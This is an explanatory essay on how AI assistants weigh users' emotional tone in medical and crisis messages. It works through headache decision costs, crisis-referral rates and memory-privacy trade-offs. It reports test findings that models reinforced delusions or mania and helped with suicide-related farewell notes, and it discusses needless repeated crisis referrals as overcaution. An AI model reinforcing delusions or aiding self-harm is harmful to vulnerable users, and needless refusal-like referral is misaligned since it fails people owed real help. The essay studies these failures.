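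In August 2026, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, released the largest independent test of how models treat people in crisis. It contains more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Companies are easier to compare this way than by their compliance with written rules, which the test does not measure.

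The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. In many of the remaining failures, a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models helped with a farewell note to loved ones, for example, or with fiction whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

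OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Transluce was testing, supplied anonymized information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce has published the terms of its agreements with them. For the question of tone, the companies' involvement is a less important limit than the fact that the simulated users were in crisis. A model that treated all strong feeling as an emergency could do well on the test, because it included nobody who sounded desperate but wasn't in crisis.

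### Two headaches and four policies

Because the rules leave so much to judgement, it helps to see what they permit in particular cases. Take two messages about headaches:

- "PLEASE help!! My head has been POUNDING all afternoon, I've been at my screen since 7 and I'm TERRIFIED it's a brain bleed!!!"
- "Weird one, lol. Got a headache out of nowhere at the gym, full strength in about two seconds. Any stretches for that?"

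The first user is frantic about what is probably a minor problem. The second mentions in passing that the pain came on suddenly, which is a warning sign. Suppose that, based on the facts alone and not the tone, the chance of a serious cause is 1% for the frantic user and 6% for the casual one. Perry and colleagues found bleeds in about 6% of hospital patients whose headaches had peaked within an hour, though people who write to a chatbot may be less ill.

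If missing a serious cause is again as bad as 40 false alarms, here needless trips to hospital, the threshold is about 2.4%.

An assistant could respond to a user's tone in four ways. It could ignore the tone. It could treat the tone as evidence of urgency, for example by multiplying the odds of a serious cause by 4 when the user is frantic and dividing them by 4 when the user is casual. It could change only the manner of its reply, or it could ask a specific question before deciding how urgent the problem is.

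A good question to ask the frantic user is whether the pain reached its worst within a minute. Suppose 60% of people with a serious cause would answer yes, and 3% of people without one. A yes would then raise the risk from 1% to about 17%, which is a reason to go to hospital, while a no would lower it to about 0.4%.

The casual user has already answered that question, so the assistant might ask about a stiff neck instead. Based on the NICE figures for that sign, the risk is about 36% after a yes and 4.5% after a no. Both are above the threshold, so the user should go whatever the answer is.

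The table shows the total harm for 1,000 users of each kind, where a needless trip is 1 unit and a missed serious case is 40.

| Policy | Advice to the frantic user | Cost | Advice to the casual user | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tone | Rest at home | 400 | Go to hospital | 940 |
| Let urgency follow the tone | Go to hospital | 990 | Rest at home | 2,400 |
| Change only the manner | Rest at home, in a gentler reply | 400 | Go to hospital, in plain words | 940 |
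| Ask a specific question first | Go to hospital only after a yes | 190 | Go to hospital after either answer | 940 |

Letting urgency follow the tone is the worst policy for both users. It sends 990 people to hospital unnecessarily and keeps 60 people with a dangerous headache at home. Asking is the best policy for the frantic user. It sends 36 of the 1,000 to hospital, including six with a serious cause, but misses four others who have one. The assistant should therefore also explain which changes would make the headache an emergency.

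Ignoring the user's tone and changing only the manner of the reply come out the same in the figures, because both lead to the same advice. But the figures leave out that a terrified person may not take in or believe a curt "rest at home", so in practice the gentler reply may be better even for the user's health.

These results depend on how informative the tone is. The multiplier of 4 is invented, and a smaller one might be justified. For the frantic user, the advice changes only if frantic messages are at least 2.5 times as common in serious cases as in minor ones. In Copenhagen, callers rated their own worry, and even the highest rating fell just short of that ratio. A listener's guess at their worry would be less informative.

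For the casual user, staying at home would be the better choice only if the tone lowered the odds by more than 60%. A worry rating of 1 or 2 lowered the odds by about two-thirds, which would be just enough. But this user has not given a rating, and nobody has measured what a low rating means among people whose headaches peaked in two seconds. Because the decision is so close, a "lol" is a poor reason to keep someone at home.

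The companies' rules favour the better policies but don't strictly require them. A model that took the casual user's request literally would supply stretches. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user would react to an overlooked consequence, and Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Under either document, the assistant should tell this user to go to hospital and then leave the choice to them.

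Under both companies' honesty standards, the assistant can't promise the frantic user that there is no bleed. OpenAI's instruction to ask when something is unclear supports asking how the pain began. Anthropic's constitution also warns against needless caution. But these provisions don't settle whether "TERRIFIED", in capitals, should count for a factor of 4, a factor of 1.2 or nothing, and the advice to a user near the threshold depends on that number.

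### The costs of asking, referring and remembering

Someone having a stroke should not have to complete a questionnaire before getting help, and some people will close the app before they answer. Suppose one user in five never replies. If the assistant withheld advice until it had an answer, then for the headache described casually, 12 of the 60 serious cases would get no advice, and the total penalty would rise from 940 to 1,232. The assistant should therefore give that user advice first and ask about the neck afterwards. For the headache described frantically, the penalty for asking would rise only from 190 to 232, still well below the 400 for not asking.

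The cases differ because the frantic user's answer can change the decision. A question is worth asking before giving advice only if at least one likely answer would move the risk across the threshold. An assistant can also avoid the delay by asking the question and giving both pieces of advice in one message, telling the user to go now if the pain peaked within a minute and to rest if it built up over the afternoon. This works less well with people who play down their symptoms, because it relies on the user to apply the test honestly.

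Constant referral has a different drawback, because most of the people it reaches may not be at risk. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which The Decoder put at 1.2 million people out of roughly 800 million. Suppose half of those people, and 5% of everyone else, write in desperate language in a given week. An assistant that offered a crisis line to everyone who did would reach 600,000 people at risk and about 40 million who were not, so only about 1.5% of the people who saw the offer would need it.

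Offering help could still be worthwhile. If failing to offer help to someone at risk is 1,000 times as bad as a needless offer, then an offer is justified when the chance of risk is above about 0.1%, far below 1.5%. But needless offers do more harm when they are repeated. A person who gets a crisis number whenever they complain about their boss may stop reading it, or may stop telling the assistant how they feel. Anthropic's rule prevents some needless offers by letting users decline them when nothing indicates a risk. An assistant can prevent more by asking the person directly whether they are thinking of harming themselves.

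An assistant that remembered how a user normally writes would need to ask fewer questions. But it would have to keep and analyse the user's earlier messages, including ones about illness, money or a marriage that had nothing to do with today's headache.

OpenAI's new rules on context limit how GPT should use what it knows about a user. GPT should not use information merely because it is available, and it should weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is out of date, misread or wrong for the audience. Cornelißen describes the Spec's example of a woman who once told GPT that she was pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to colleagues. The draft must not reveal her pregnancy. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for the draft to say that she "tends to overreact".

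A stored judgement about someone's temperament can also do harm without being disclosed. If an assistant has noted that a user exaggerates, it may discount a message that is accurate, as some clinicians discount women's reports of pain. The note is an inference, and the user may never have seen it. Cornelißen reports that GPT should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. This would let a user discover and dispute such a note, but only if they think to ask.

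An assistant can get much of the benefit of a stored profile by asking "Is this like your usual headaches?", because the user then supplies the comparison. Memory is more valuable for people who cannot or will not make the comparison themselves, such as someone whose mood has been sinking for weeks but who describes each day as fine. ChatGPT's short-lived safety notes are a compromise for such cases, and are less intrusive than a permanent profile of how a person expresses feeling.

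Some people fake distress to get what they want, so strong emotion alone should not persuade an assistant to do something it would otherwise refuse.
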